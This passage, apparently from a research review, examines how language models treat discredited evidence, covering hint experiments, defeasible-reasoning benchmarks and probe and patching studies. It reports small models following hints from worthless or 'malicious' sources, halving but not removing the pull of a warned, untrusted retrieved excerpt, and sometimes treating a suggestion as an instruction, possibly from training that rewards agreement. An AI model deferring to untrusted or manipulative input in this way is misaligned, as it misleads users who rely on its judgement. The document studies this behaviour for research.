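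Wording can affect b2. A model may give "not black" less weight than it should because the phrase contains the word "black". Suppose the model gives "black" a weight of 2.20 but "not black" a weight of only −1.10. If news of guessing then cancels both completely, b2 is −0.55, although the model has done exactly what it should. Asking about two colours, black and white, avoids the "not". Negative words in the note, such as "unreliable", may also push a model towards answering "no". If half the questions ask whether the car was black and half whether it was white, this push will favour each colour equally often.

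A test can also easily change two things at once. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of Google's Gemma 4, replaced an early interaction test because that test varied both the framing of a header and the presence of a cue. Adding a note to the witness file also makes the file longer and mentions the witness again. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* describes a suitable control, which puts an uninformative sentence where the other condition has its pressure line.

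Showing that evidence was undercut also requires showing that b2 is zero, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. Li and colleagues handled a similar problem by writing the same information in four ways and measuring how much a model's answers varied. They counted two conditions as equivalent only if the difference between them was reliably smaller than this variation. The same standard would suit b2 for an undercutter and b3 for a rebutter.

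Another problem with internal measurements is that a probe trained to separate files in which the car was black from files in which it wasn't may instead detect the topic, or just the word "black". Such a probe would find a strong slope even in the files where the witness was guessing, because the model still represents what she said. It would help to train the probe on files where the wording doesn't match the right answer, such as files about a witness who always says the opposite of what she saw. The researcher should also check that pushing the model's state along the probe's direction changes the model's answer.

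Attention may also be a result of the model's choice rather than a cause of it. Gupta and colleagues measured how often certain heads attended most to the letter of the option that a cue had suggested. They warn that this measure partly reflects which option the model is about to choose. In the witness file, less attention to "black" could likewise be a result of the model's becoming undecided. To find out whether it is the cause, a researcher would have to restore the attention and see whether the answer goes back to "black".

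## How language models respond when evidence is discredited

Multiple-choice questions offer a simple test of whether a model ignores worthless evidence. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no more accurate than chance, so its suggestion should not change the model's answer.

### Hints from sources that know nothing

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (October 2026) is the most direct test of how language models respond when evidence is discredited. It tested three small open models that reason in writing before they answer: Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each of 800 exam-style questions per model, the researchers picked one option as the target, whether or not it was correct. They sampled the model's answer hundreds of times without a hint and hundreds of times with one, and measured how far the hint moved the log-odds of the target.

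The simplest hints had the form "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same sentence with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of the professor. The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the named answer by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and in one piece of written reasoning Qwen concluded, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." An ideal reasoner would shift as much as Qwen did for the dog's hint if the dog were right 79% of the time.

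A user who mentions a dog's opinion may be joking or giving their own opinion. So the researchers ran another experiment on Qwen and Gemma, with 200 questions each, in which they told the model how reliable the source was. They described an independent predictor that is correct with a given probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and then gave its prediction. The table compares the average shift in log-odds with the shift that Bayes' rule requires, for seven of the nine probabilities they tried.

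| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Only the 25% row, where the hint comes from a predictor no better than chance, tests pure undercutting, and both models fail it. Each model chose the target 49% of the time without a hint. With the hint, Gemma chose it 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. Gemma's shift would be justified if the predictor were right 62% of the time, and Qwen's if it were right 83% of the time.

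When the stated accuracy is below 25%, the prediction is evidence against the option it names. At 0% it rules that option out, but both models still moved towards it.

The models responded to the stated accuracy, but too weakly. Raising it from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift. It added 1.46 in Qwen, about a quarter of the correct amount, and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen's shift therefore seems to combine a weak response to the stated accuracy with a large component that does not depend on it, while Gemma's shift consists of little besides that component.

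In one respect, the models treated hints as a Bayesian would treat an independent report. In the main experiment, a hint from a given source added roughly the same amount to the target's log-odds on average, whether the model initially gave the target a low or high probability. It also left the relative probabilities of the other three options almost unchanged. Their mistake was to give the hint nearly the same weight however its source was described. In the terms of the earlier regression, the cue has its own effect, but most of the interaction that undercutting requires is missing.

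The order of the information should have made the task easier. The predictor's accuracy came before its prediction, so the model could have treated the prediction as worthless from the start, with no earlier conclusion to withdraw.

### Contrary advice, malice and warnings

The same models moved away from an option when the researchers replaced the professor's hint with "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)". The average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. Like a rebutter, this statement is evidence against the option, although here it replaced the original hint instead of competing with it. The result also shows that the models don't simply favour any option that the prompt mentions. However, they did not move away from an option when the evidence against it was only implied by the poor record of the predictor that chose it, which meant the choice was probably wrong.

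Another version attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". This undercuts the suggestion and may also make it evidence for the other options, since someone who wants to mislead will usually recommend a wrong answer. The average shift towards the suggestion should therefore be zero or negative, but it was 0.44 in both models, though this was far less than for the dog. The shift varied widely between questions, and on some it was away from the suggestion. In the written reasoning, the model sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent and sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction.

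A cue's residue is the influence it keeps after the context has cancelled or corrected it. Malicious hints tended to leave more residue on questions where ordinary hints also worked well, with a correlation across questions of 0.48 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma. From the questions where Qwen's target was a wrong option, the researchers also selected the roughly one-fifth on which the friend's hint had moved it most. On these, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random selection. The discredited hint therefore probably works partly in the same way as a trusted one, but more weakly.

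A warning is a more realistic kind of undercutter. The researchers put hints inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, as if the model had retrieved it. In half of these prompts, they preceded the excerpt with a one-sentence warning that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. They used 200 questions per model, and almost all the targets were wrong answers.

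| Model and source | Shift without warning | Shift with warning | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.67 | 1.71 | 47% |
| Qwen, dog | 2.01 | 0.99 | 49% |
| Gemma, professor | 3.60 | 2.06 | 57% |
| Gemma, dog | 3.18 | 1.63 | 51% |

A model that fully accepted the warning would have a shift of zero. Here the warning removed only about half of the hint's influence.

These figures also allow a rough version of the test in which a researcher strengthens the cue. If the warning opposed the hint by a fixed amount, it would reduce the effects of strong and weak hints equally. In Qwen, the warning reduced the effect of the professor's hint by 1.96 and that of the dog's by 1.02, about half of each. That looks more like scaling the hint down than opposing it by a fixed amount, though an opposing effect that grows with the hint would give the same result. In Gemma, the reductions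 were 1.54 and 1.55, but the two hints were too close in strength to distinguish the explanations.

Two sources are too few to settle the matter. The researchers also left out the most helpful comparisons, which were the warning with a hint of "not (X)" and the warning without any hint. Without them, we can't tell whether the warning affects the answer independently of the hint. The warning is also partly an instruction, so a model could comply with it without judging that the excerpt is unreliable.

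All these results come from models with about 2 or 3 billion parameters. Estimating each shift took up to 500 written answers per question and condition, which the researchers found too expensive for large models. The strongest current models may do much better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 did well in the coin experiments described earlier, but those experiments didn't involve discredited evidence.

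### Explaining away, and why worthless hints still work

Language models do better at explaining away. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most models lowered their estimate of the probability of one cause after being told that another was present, often by more than people did. This is puzzling because explaining away is so similar to undercutting. If a model can infer that a cat allergy makes a sneeze poor evidence of a cold, it should also be able to infer that a random guess is poor evidence about the answer to an exam question.

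One possible reason is that the two tasks call attention to different things. In a problem about a sneeze, the allergy is part of the story, and the question is about the cold, a rival explanation. Ordinary knowledge about allergies may be enough to get the direction of the change right. In the hint experiments, the question is about an exam subject, not the predictor. The model has to notice that 25% is the chance rate for four options, conclude that the prediction carries no information, and ignore it when answering.

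Training may also reward models for following hints. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement, and developers use such ratings to train models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* describes an experiment on the possible effects of such a reward, using a very small transformer and 800 artificial questions. The researchers first taught the network to respond correctly to hints from two sources, raising the log-odds of the suggested answer by 1 for the strong source and leaving them unchanged for the weak source, whose hints carried no information. Then they rewarded the network for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source it came from, and penalised it for departing from its previous behaviour.

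If R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal solution to this training problem adds R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer when there is a hint. With a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.6, that is 1.67 for both sources. Training can also change how the network answers when there is no hint. The final effect of a hint is therefore

Δ = A + B − C

where A is the hint's effect before this training, B is how much training changed the answer to the prompt with the hint, and C is how much it changed the answer to the same prompt without one. After training, the weak source had a substantial effect and the strong source a larger one. This resembles Qwen's behaviour, with a push that ignores reliability and a smaller response to reliability on top. But it shows only that such training could produce the pattern. The researchers had no access to the training histories of Qwen or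 Gemma.

If this explanation is right, a model could correctly represent a prediction in the prompt as worthless evidence and still follow it, because a separate tendency to agree with the prompt makes the predicted option more likely. Asking the model for both its answer and a rating of how informative the prediction is would help to test this. If it rated the prediction as worthless but still moved towards it, the model would have assessed the evidence correctly but failed to use that assessment in its answer.

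The comparison with explaining away would also be fairer if the same models did both tasks. Some of the difference may arise because the hint experiments used small models.

### Benchmarks that mix the two kinds of defeat

Benchmarks of defeasible reasoning cover more models, including much larger ones, but their main scores don't separate undercutting from rebuttal. In an early example, δ-NLI (Rachel Rudinger and colleagues, 2020), models judge whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. Evidence that a witness was guessing and testimony from a second witness who contradicts the first would both count as weakening, so a model can get a perfect score without distinguishing them. The task is also no longer very hard. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scores 82.4% on it.

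In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generic statements such as "birds fly". Most of the patterns involving defeat concern rebuttal. In one, Tweety is a bird but doesn't fly, so the premises contradict the default conclusion. In another, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the two groups have opposite default attitudes to pacifism, so neither conclusion follows. In a third, Tweety is a penguin, and the more specific rule about penguins takes precedence.

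In the pattern closest to undercutting, heavy blocks are normally on the table, but block A may be an exception. The model has to say whether block B is on the table, and should still conclude that it is. This tests whether a defeater for one case spreads to another, as would moving the news about the guessing witness to the camera footage. But it doesn't test whether the model stops relying on the rule for block A.

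Several leading models did well on the 15 less controversial patterns, but results varied widely. Most models either failed to distinguish a default conclusion from one that follows with certainty, or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". On that reading, a bird that can't fly contradicts the rule, rather than being an exception to which the rule doesn't apply. Asking models to reason step by step often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11% among models that scored above 75% without it.

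### Recognising a defeater without acting on it

*DeReLab* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a newer benchmark, presents information one fact at a time, so a model has to revise an answer it has already given. Its 900 generated conversations are about invented things such as a "Kitylu", which keeps models from relying on what they know about real things such as birds. After each new fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a conclusion holds. In conversations about default rules, it also reports whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.

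Across all tasks, GPT-5.1 averaged 72.5% and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.2%. Most models handled facts that supported their current answer much better than facts that defeated it. In the conversations about default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time when it had answered "yes" and a new fact defeated the conclusion.

Some models recognised the defeater but failed to use it. In these cases, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. This resembles a model judging a hint worthless and following it anyway. But the labels may overstate how well models understand the effect of a fact. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label before the answer rather than after, Qwen3-32B's share of correct labels fell from 80% to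 41%.

*DeReLab* scores a defeated conclusion as "no" whether it was undercut or rebutted. Some of its defeaters are exceptions that block a rule, as McCarthy's abnormality predicates do, and others are facts that count against the conclusion. If an exception only blocks the rule, nothing shows that the conclusion is false, so "unknown" would be the better answer. A model that responded to an undercutter as Pollock recommends could therefore lose marks. Sadhu and colleagues describe models that kept answering "yes", which is wrong for either kind of defeater, but the accuracy figures also count any "unknown" answers as errors.

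The conversations also test whether a model applies an exception to the right target. Some facts concern a different branch of a family of categories and shouldn't affect the answer. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer after 36% of these facts. GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%, though GPT-5.1 is also bad at acting on defeaters that do apply.

Negative wording can mislead models too. When a conclusion about a default rule was already defeated, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 84% of additional facts that were irrelevant but sounded negative as weakening the conclusion.

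Written reasoning helped greatly here, unlike in the earlier study of generics. When Qwen3-32B answered directly, its accuracy on default rules was 67 percentage points lower for defeating facts than for supporting ones. When it reasoned first, the gap almost disappeared. The two studies' results may differ because Qwen3-32B was trained to reason this way, whereas Kirkpatrick and Sterken changed only the prompt. Reasoning does not fully solve the problem, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still makes errors.

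### Writing an exception

In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) asks a model to write an exception to a rule, rather than giving it one and asking what follows. Each problem contains a general rule with an abnormality predicate and several worlds of 9 to 12 objects each, where some objects seem to break the rule. The model has to write a single formula that specifies which objects are abnormal. A computer then checks whether the formula removes every conflict and counts the objects it marks as exceptions.

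The task combines the two kinds of defeat. The observations contradict what the rule predicts, as rebutters do, and the model has to respond by writing a condition that switches the rule off, as an undercutter does. A formula that marks every object as abnormal would remove the conflicts, so the difficulty is in marking no more exceptions than necessary.

Batzoglou gave 600 problems to eleven models. The strongest of those that usually wrote valid formulas, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than the theoretical minimum. When Batzoglou applied the formulas to new worlds, this excess roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the task. In the strictest version, which required a formula to work however the missing facts turned out, many formulas that had worked on the original worlds failed on new ones. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum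 but wrote long formulas that often failed on new worlds, which suggests it was listing particular cases instead of finding a general reason for the exceptions.

### Naming undercutters

*ArgGYM* is the only one of these benchmarks that requires models to name the kind of attack. Deveci and colleagues built its 1,440 problems on ASPIC+, so a program can work out the correct answers. The twelve tasks range from deciding which claims survive to building an argument that defeats a given claim. Models completely solved from 0% of the problems (Qwen3.5-0.8B) to 82.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash at its highest reasoning setting).

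In the defeat diagnosis task, the model receives premises, rules and a claim that they fail to justify. It has to find every point at which the support for the claim fails, name the attacker, and say whether the attack is a premise attack, a rebuttal or an undercut. Some problems also ask why the attacker survives a counterattack. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved only 60.8% of the problems completely. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 57.5% completely but averaged 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit, so it found most of the failures but often missed or misdescribed at least one.

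The score combines all three kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether undercuts are harder to recognise than rebuttals. The model also has to report the name of a rule for an undercut, a conclusion for a rebuttal and a premise for a premise attack. Once it finds an attack's target, it can tell the kind from the notation, without judging how a piece of news affects the evidence, as it would have to with a witness's testimony.

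Another task, in which models label claims as justified, overruled or undecided, gives indirect evidence about the difference. The claim that a car was black would be overruled if the only witness was guessing, and undecided if two equally good witnesses disagreed. Deveci and colleagues analysed 20 configurations of untrained models in detail, and in 16 of them the models did worse on claims whose correct label was "undecided". Evenly balanced conflicts may therefore be harder for models than cases where a claim is overruled. But a stronger rebuttal also overrules a claim, so this result doesn't isolate undercutting.

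These results cover recent Gemini models but not Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. They also show that benchmarks of defeasible reasoning don't all measure the same ability. Among 12 model configurations, those that did better on *ArgGYM* also tended to do better on δ-NLI (rank correlation 0.82). For *DEFREASING*, a benchmark about inheriting properties from a category, the correlation was −0.38.

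### What training improves

Deveci and colleagues could also use *ArgGYM* problems for training, because a program can check every answer. They rewarded Qwen3.5-4B for complete solutions, gave partial credit on four tasks, and tested it on 1,440 problems it had not trained on. Training raised the share it solved from 20.4% to 53.3%. It also improved by 32 percentage points on levels beyond those in its training, so it had not just memorised particular kinds of problem.

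Most of the gain came from tasks in which the model changes a set of arguments to reach a required result, such as defeating or defending a claim. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on these tasks, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks in which it analyses arguments, including defeat diagnosis. A model can therefore become good at producing defeaters while remaining poor at working out what existing ones do.

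Little of this carried over to reasoning in ordinary language. The score on δ-NLI rose by 2 percentage points, partly because the model more often gave its answer in a readable form. The score on the nonmonotonic reasoning questions in another benchmark, LogicBench, fell by 2 points. Belief-R tests whether a model withdraws an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it, and Qwen3.5-4B almost never did so before or after the training.

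## What probes and interventions show about discredited evidence

In tests, models often keep following discredited evidence, but their answers don't show what happens to that evidence inside them. Several studies have examined models' internal states when later text corrects earlier text, or when a source is unreliable. None set out to compare undercutting with outweighing, but each partly answers whether a model registers a defeater, whether the defeater cancels the cue or opposes it, and whether an observer can tell.

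### The reading a model gives up

Garden-path sentences lead readers into one reading and then make them abandon it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested 24 open models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, to see whether the abandoned reading still affects how they treat later sentences.

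After the garden-path sentence, the model reads a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured the log-odds that the model treats "the baby" as what the nurse washed and not as the start of a new clause. A missing comma in the earlier sentence could change these log-odds by itself, because a model might pick up the habit of leaving commas out. The choice of verb could change them too. Ding therefore compared four versions of the earlier sentence, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma after the verb:

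residue = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

This is an interaction, like the one that undercutting produces. It is positive only if leaving out the comma has a larger effect after "hunted", which can take an object, than after "slept", which can't. Only the version with "hunted" and no comma leads a reader to think at first that the man hunted the deer.

On the main set of sentences, the residue was positive in all 22 models tested and averaged 0.72 in log-odds, about three-quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man really does hunt the deer. When Ding compared against "they", which can't be an object, instead of the comma, 0.47 of the 0.72 remained, so a punctuation habit doesn't explain most of the residue. The residue also appeared in text the models wrote, raising the share of completions with an object by an average of 5 percentage points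 in 12 models.

The abandoned reading can survive because "ran" comes after "the deer" and can't change the activations there. Activations after "ran" can represent the corrected reading, but tokens in later sentences can attend to both places. To find out which the model uses, Ding overwrote the activations at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. Across nine models, this left between 1% and 71% of the residue, and only about 1% in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Overwriting the activations at "ran into the woods" left the residue intact on average, and nearly doubled it in the two largest models.

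A probe could tell from the activations at "the deer" whether the noun was an object or a subject, with 96% to 99% accuracy. But Ding could not remove the effect of this information by changing one direction. In four of seven models, pushing along a direction built from the same contrast removed no more of the residue than pushing in random directions.

Ding also measured the models' surprisal at the word that resolves a second garden-path sentence, which should be higher if a model still favoured an object. The average effect was only 0.05, but patching showed that two large effects were nearly offsetting each other. In all nine models, overwriting "the deer" lowered the effect, by 0.26 to 1.11, and overwriting the main clause raised it, by 0.22 to 2.00. The abandoned reading favoured an object, while the resolved clause favoured a new clause. The abandoned reading was therefore opposed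 rather than cancelled, and patching could detect this even though the net effect was almost zero.

The comparison with discredited testimony has limits. "Ran" is mainly a rebutter, because it is a reason to think that the deer is a subject. The residue also concerns the grammar of a different sentence, not whether the model concludes that the man hunted the deer. When asked whether the man hunted the deer, models, like people, do answer "yes" more often after a garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma. But the sentences with the most residue did not produce the most wrong answers.

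### Where a corrected value travels

Ding's other main experiment is closer to ordinary discredited evidence. The model reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then has to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". There were 200 items, about days, cities, colours and other facts. In the control version, the first sentence says the dinner is on Thursday, so "Thursday" appears equally often but there is no earlier claim about the meeting.

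In eight of nine models, the corrected version raised the log-odds of Thursday against Monday by 0.6 to 2.3 compared with the control, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 to 10. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the log-odds by 2.2.

These figures don't show that the models answered "Thursday". If the log-odds were −6 in the control and −4 after the correction, the probability of "Thursday" would rise from 0.2% to 1.8%, and the model would still almost always answer "Monday". The comparison with the control therefore can't establish Ding's conclusion that eight models still prefer the corrected value.

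The models do register the correction. When Ding blocked the answer's attention to the correcting sentence, the pull towards Thursday grew in all nine.

In six models, blocking attention from the answer to the old statement, "Thursday", did not remove the pull. Ding gives figures for five of them, in which 110% to 208% of the pull remained. But when Ding blocked attention to the old statement from the positions after it, at most 21% remained. In these models, the positions between the old statement and the answer, including those of the correction, pick up the old value and pass it on. This makes sense, because a model has to attend to the old statement to work out what the correction corrects.

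In the other three models, the answer depended more on reading the old statement directly. Blocking that link left 16% of the pull in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% in Llama-3.1-70B, and reversed the small pull in Qwen2.5-32B.

This complicates any test for undercutting that measures only attention from the answer. Even if the last position barely attends to the guessing witness's statement, and blocking this attention changes nothing, the statement could still influence the answer. The note about guessing could be carrying "black" forward, just as the correction carries "Thursday".

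Ding also tested whether a warning placed before a statement changes how the model represents it. Ding put "Mistake:" before the old statement in one version of the text, then copied the statement's activations from that version into the version with the later correction. In the eight models with a positive pull, at least 72% of the pull remained. Either the statement's own tokens carry little information about the warning, or later positions make little use of that information.

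Doubt can act on a model's stored representation of a statement, at least when researchers induce the doubt. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models' own wrong answers, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. When questioned separately, the models gave facts that contradicted these answers, yet they spontaneously retracted at most about a quarter of the answers. A probe trained on other true and false answers was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct.

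Yang and Jia then pushed the activation at the end of an answer in the direction that the probe data associated with incorrect answers. To see how this affected later text, they copied either the changed attention weights or the changed value vectors, which hold the information that attention fetches, into an unaltered run. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 57% of wrong answers without either change, 59% with the new weights and 98% with the new value vectors. The push therefore worked mostly by changing what attention fetched, not how much attention the answer received. The comparison somewhat favours the value vectors, because they copied those at every layer but copied weights only for selected heads. With the new value vectors, the model also retracted nearly all its correct answers, so the push produced general doubt about an answer, not a response to a reason for doubting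 it.

### Whether a correction undercuts or rebuts

A correction both undercuts and rebuts the earlier statement. The word "Correction" would withdraw that statement whichever day it had named, so it passes De Benedetto and Peruzzi's test for an undercutter. "The meeting is on Monday" is a rebutter because it is a reason to think that the meeting is not on Thursday, and would be one even if nobody had mentioned Thursday.

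The difference shows up in how Thursday compares with a day that nobody mentioned, such as Friday.

| What follows "The meeting is on Thursday" | Most probable day | Thursday compared with Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker adds, "I was only guessing" | None stands out | Equally probable |
| An equally reliable colleague says Monday | Thursday and Monday tie | Much more probable |
| "Correction: The meeting is on Monday" | Monday | Equally or somewhat more probable |

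A model may be right to consider Thursday somewhat more likely than Friday after a correction, because the correction could be wrong. Suppose corrections are wrong 2% of the time, and in half of those cases the original day was right. Thursday then has a probability of 1%. In the control, where nobody has said the meeting is on Thursday, the 2% is spread evenly over six days, so Thursday gets 0.33%. The original statement therefore triples the odds of Thursday, a pull of 1.10 in log-odds. This is within the range that Ding found, so a pull of that size doesn't prove that a model has made a mistake.

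The old value's remaining influence does not show how the correction works inside the model. It could remain because a gate closes only partly, or because the new value merely outweighs the old one. Ding's experiment shows that models register corrections, and it traces the path of the old value. But separating cancellation from opposition would require versions in which the speaker only withdraws the day, or in which somebody else contradicts it.

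### An undercutter that models overlook

Sometimes the defeater is part of the evidence and nobody points it out. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of a company's customers who stay. They varied how an analyst presented an estimate and how many of the other sources agreed with it. In some versions, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 customers, which should give an interval more than 50 times as wide.

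The impossible interval undercuts the estimate, because the interval would be just as suspicious if the estimate pointed the other way. The other sources' contrary estimates rebut the estimate.

When Pradhan and Goley asked the six models to review the analyst's claim by itself, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, when no other source agreed with the analyst, impossible statistics still increased the models' reliance on the analyst about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged over three subjects. In the example about customers, the five models whose written reasoning was available questioned the interval only 12% to 29% of the time. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

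Results differed between subjects, which is not visible in the average. Models rarely recognised the flaw in one of the other examples, about marketing, even in isolation, so their failure there may reflect missing knowledge. In the customer example, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost the same share of influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics. Opus gave the analyst 60% in both cases, compared with 72% when the statistics were valid. In that example at least, these models removed what the statistics would have added. They kept relying on the analyst's description of the method, which was reasonable in itself but came from someone whose numbers could not be right.

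Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, at the last position of the prompt. One probe separated appropriate methods from irrelevant technical jargon, and another separated valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another to see whether the models represented the distinction in a general way. The scores below give the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

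| What the probe separates | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Method from jargon, four sources | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, four sources | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, one source alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The models therefore had a general representation of whether a source wrote like a competent analyst, but when several sources were present, the probes found no general representation of whether a source's numbers were possible. The scores for a single source also need careful reading, because a probe trained on customers or marketing often ranked the public health examples backwards, and Pradhan and Goley counted a consistent reversal as success. So even when a source appeared alone, the models had no single direction that represented "these statistics are impossible".

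Interventions gave the same result as the probes. Pradhan and Goley corrupted the words that presented the analyst's claim, then restored them one layer at a time. In Qwen, restoring the claim had almost the same effect at each layer whether its statistics were impossible or valid. They also measured what each part of the model added directly to the answer. Several parts reduced the analyst's influence when the method was jargon, but none reduced it when the statistics were impossible. If a model fails to register an undercutter, it neither cancels the discredited evidence nor opposes it, so there is no such process to find.

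But in the customer example, OLMo must have detected at some point that the statistics were impossible, since the analyst's share of influence was 65% with valid statistics and 51% with impossible ones. It may have done so while writing its reasoning, which came after the position the probes read. A second set of probes at the end of the reasoning also scored near chance, but these too had to transfer between subjects, so they would have missed a representation specific to one subject.

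Telling the models which statistical checks to make was of limited help. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism because trust in valid statistics often fell too. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose reliance on the analyst fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones, on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst).

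A model's output scores sometimes contain information that its answer doesn't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" (the log-odds) was usually larger for valid conclusions, and ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones by this gap scored 0.887. A researcher should therefore check the log-odds of a model's answers before training a probe to find out whether the model has registered a defeater.

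### What truth probes respond to

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how probes for truth rate a conclusion when a premise changes. They gave versions of Llama 2 and OLMo a school science question, some premises labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and a proposed answer. For example, one premise was that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the proposed answer was that its shortest days are in June. The table gives the average probability that their most accurate probe of Llama-2-7B assigned to the answer.

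| Premises | Answer the premises support | Answer the premises contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "correct" | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Labelled "incorrect" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Labelling the premises "incorrect" moved both averages towards the middle. Under the crossed design, cancellation should produce this pattern, with a much smaller slope and an unchanged level. An opposing push would have moved both averages in the same direction.

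The label is a premise attack, however, so cancellation is no surprise. An undercutter, which leaves the premise standing, would be a harder test.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of premises labelled "correct" towards "false" along the probe's direction in Llama-2-13B. Supported answers became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted answers became more probable. A premise therefore influences what follows partly through this direction, although most of the effect in the table must have other causes or require a larger shift.

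The same kind of probe seemed to ignore the label on another set of texts, which described pictures. Labelling a description "incorrect" lowered the probability of a supported statement only from 0.90 to 0.81. This may be sensible. "Four children are playing in some water" could be incorrect only because there are five children, in which case it would still be true that the children are wet.

Irrelevant text is a greater problem for these probes. In the science questions, replacing the premises with unrelated ones moved the probe's output 58% as much as adding the real premises did, and random characters moved it 52% as much. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in models' answers. They put 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, before a true statement.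 Across 21 models, this often made a model stop accepting more than half of the true statements it had otherwise accepted. So if a truth probe's output falls after a note about guessing, that is weak evidence of undercutting unless an irrelevant note has less effect.

A probe may also fail to separate how well an argument supports its conclusion from whether the conclusion is true. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave ten models two-premise arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. Qwen2.5-32B classified all the valid arguments as valid when the conclusion was true, such as "some dogs are canines", but only 61% of them when it was false, such as "some dogs are cats". It also classified about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions as valid.

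Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for validity by subtracting the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using statements the model called true or false. The cosine similarity between the two directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely. The validity direction had a similarity of at most 0.13 with directions for harmlessness and for relations between categories. Adding the plausibility direction could change a model's judgement of validity, and adding the validity direction could change its judgement of plausibility.

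An undercut argument resembles an invalid argument whose conclusion may still be true, whereas a rebutter suggests that the conclusion is false. If the model represents "badly supported" and "false" along similar directions, a probe trained on one will partly detect the other, and could indicate a rebutter when the model has represented an undercutter.

The overlap may partly reflect where Bertolazzi and colleagues looked. The directions controlled judgements only in late layers, at the position just before the model wrote its verdict, and "valid" and "true" are related words. The overlap is also only partial. Adding a vector that captured the difference between the two tasks slightly raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy and cut its bias from 0.348 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer. So the model represents validity separately to some extent, and a carefully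 built probe might read it.

### The dispute over belief monitoring

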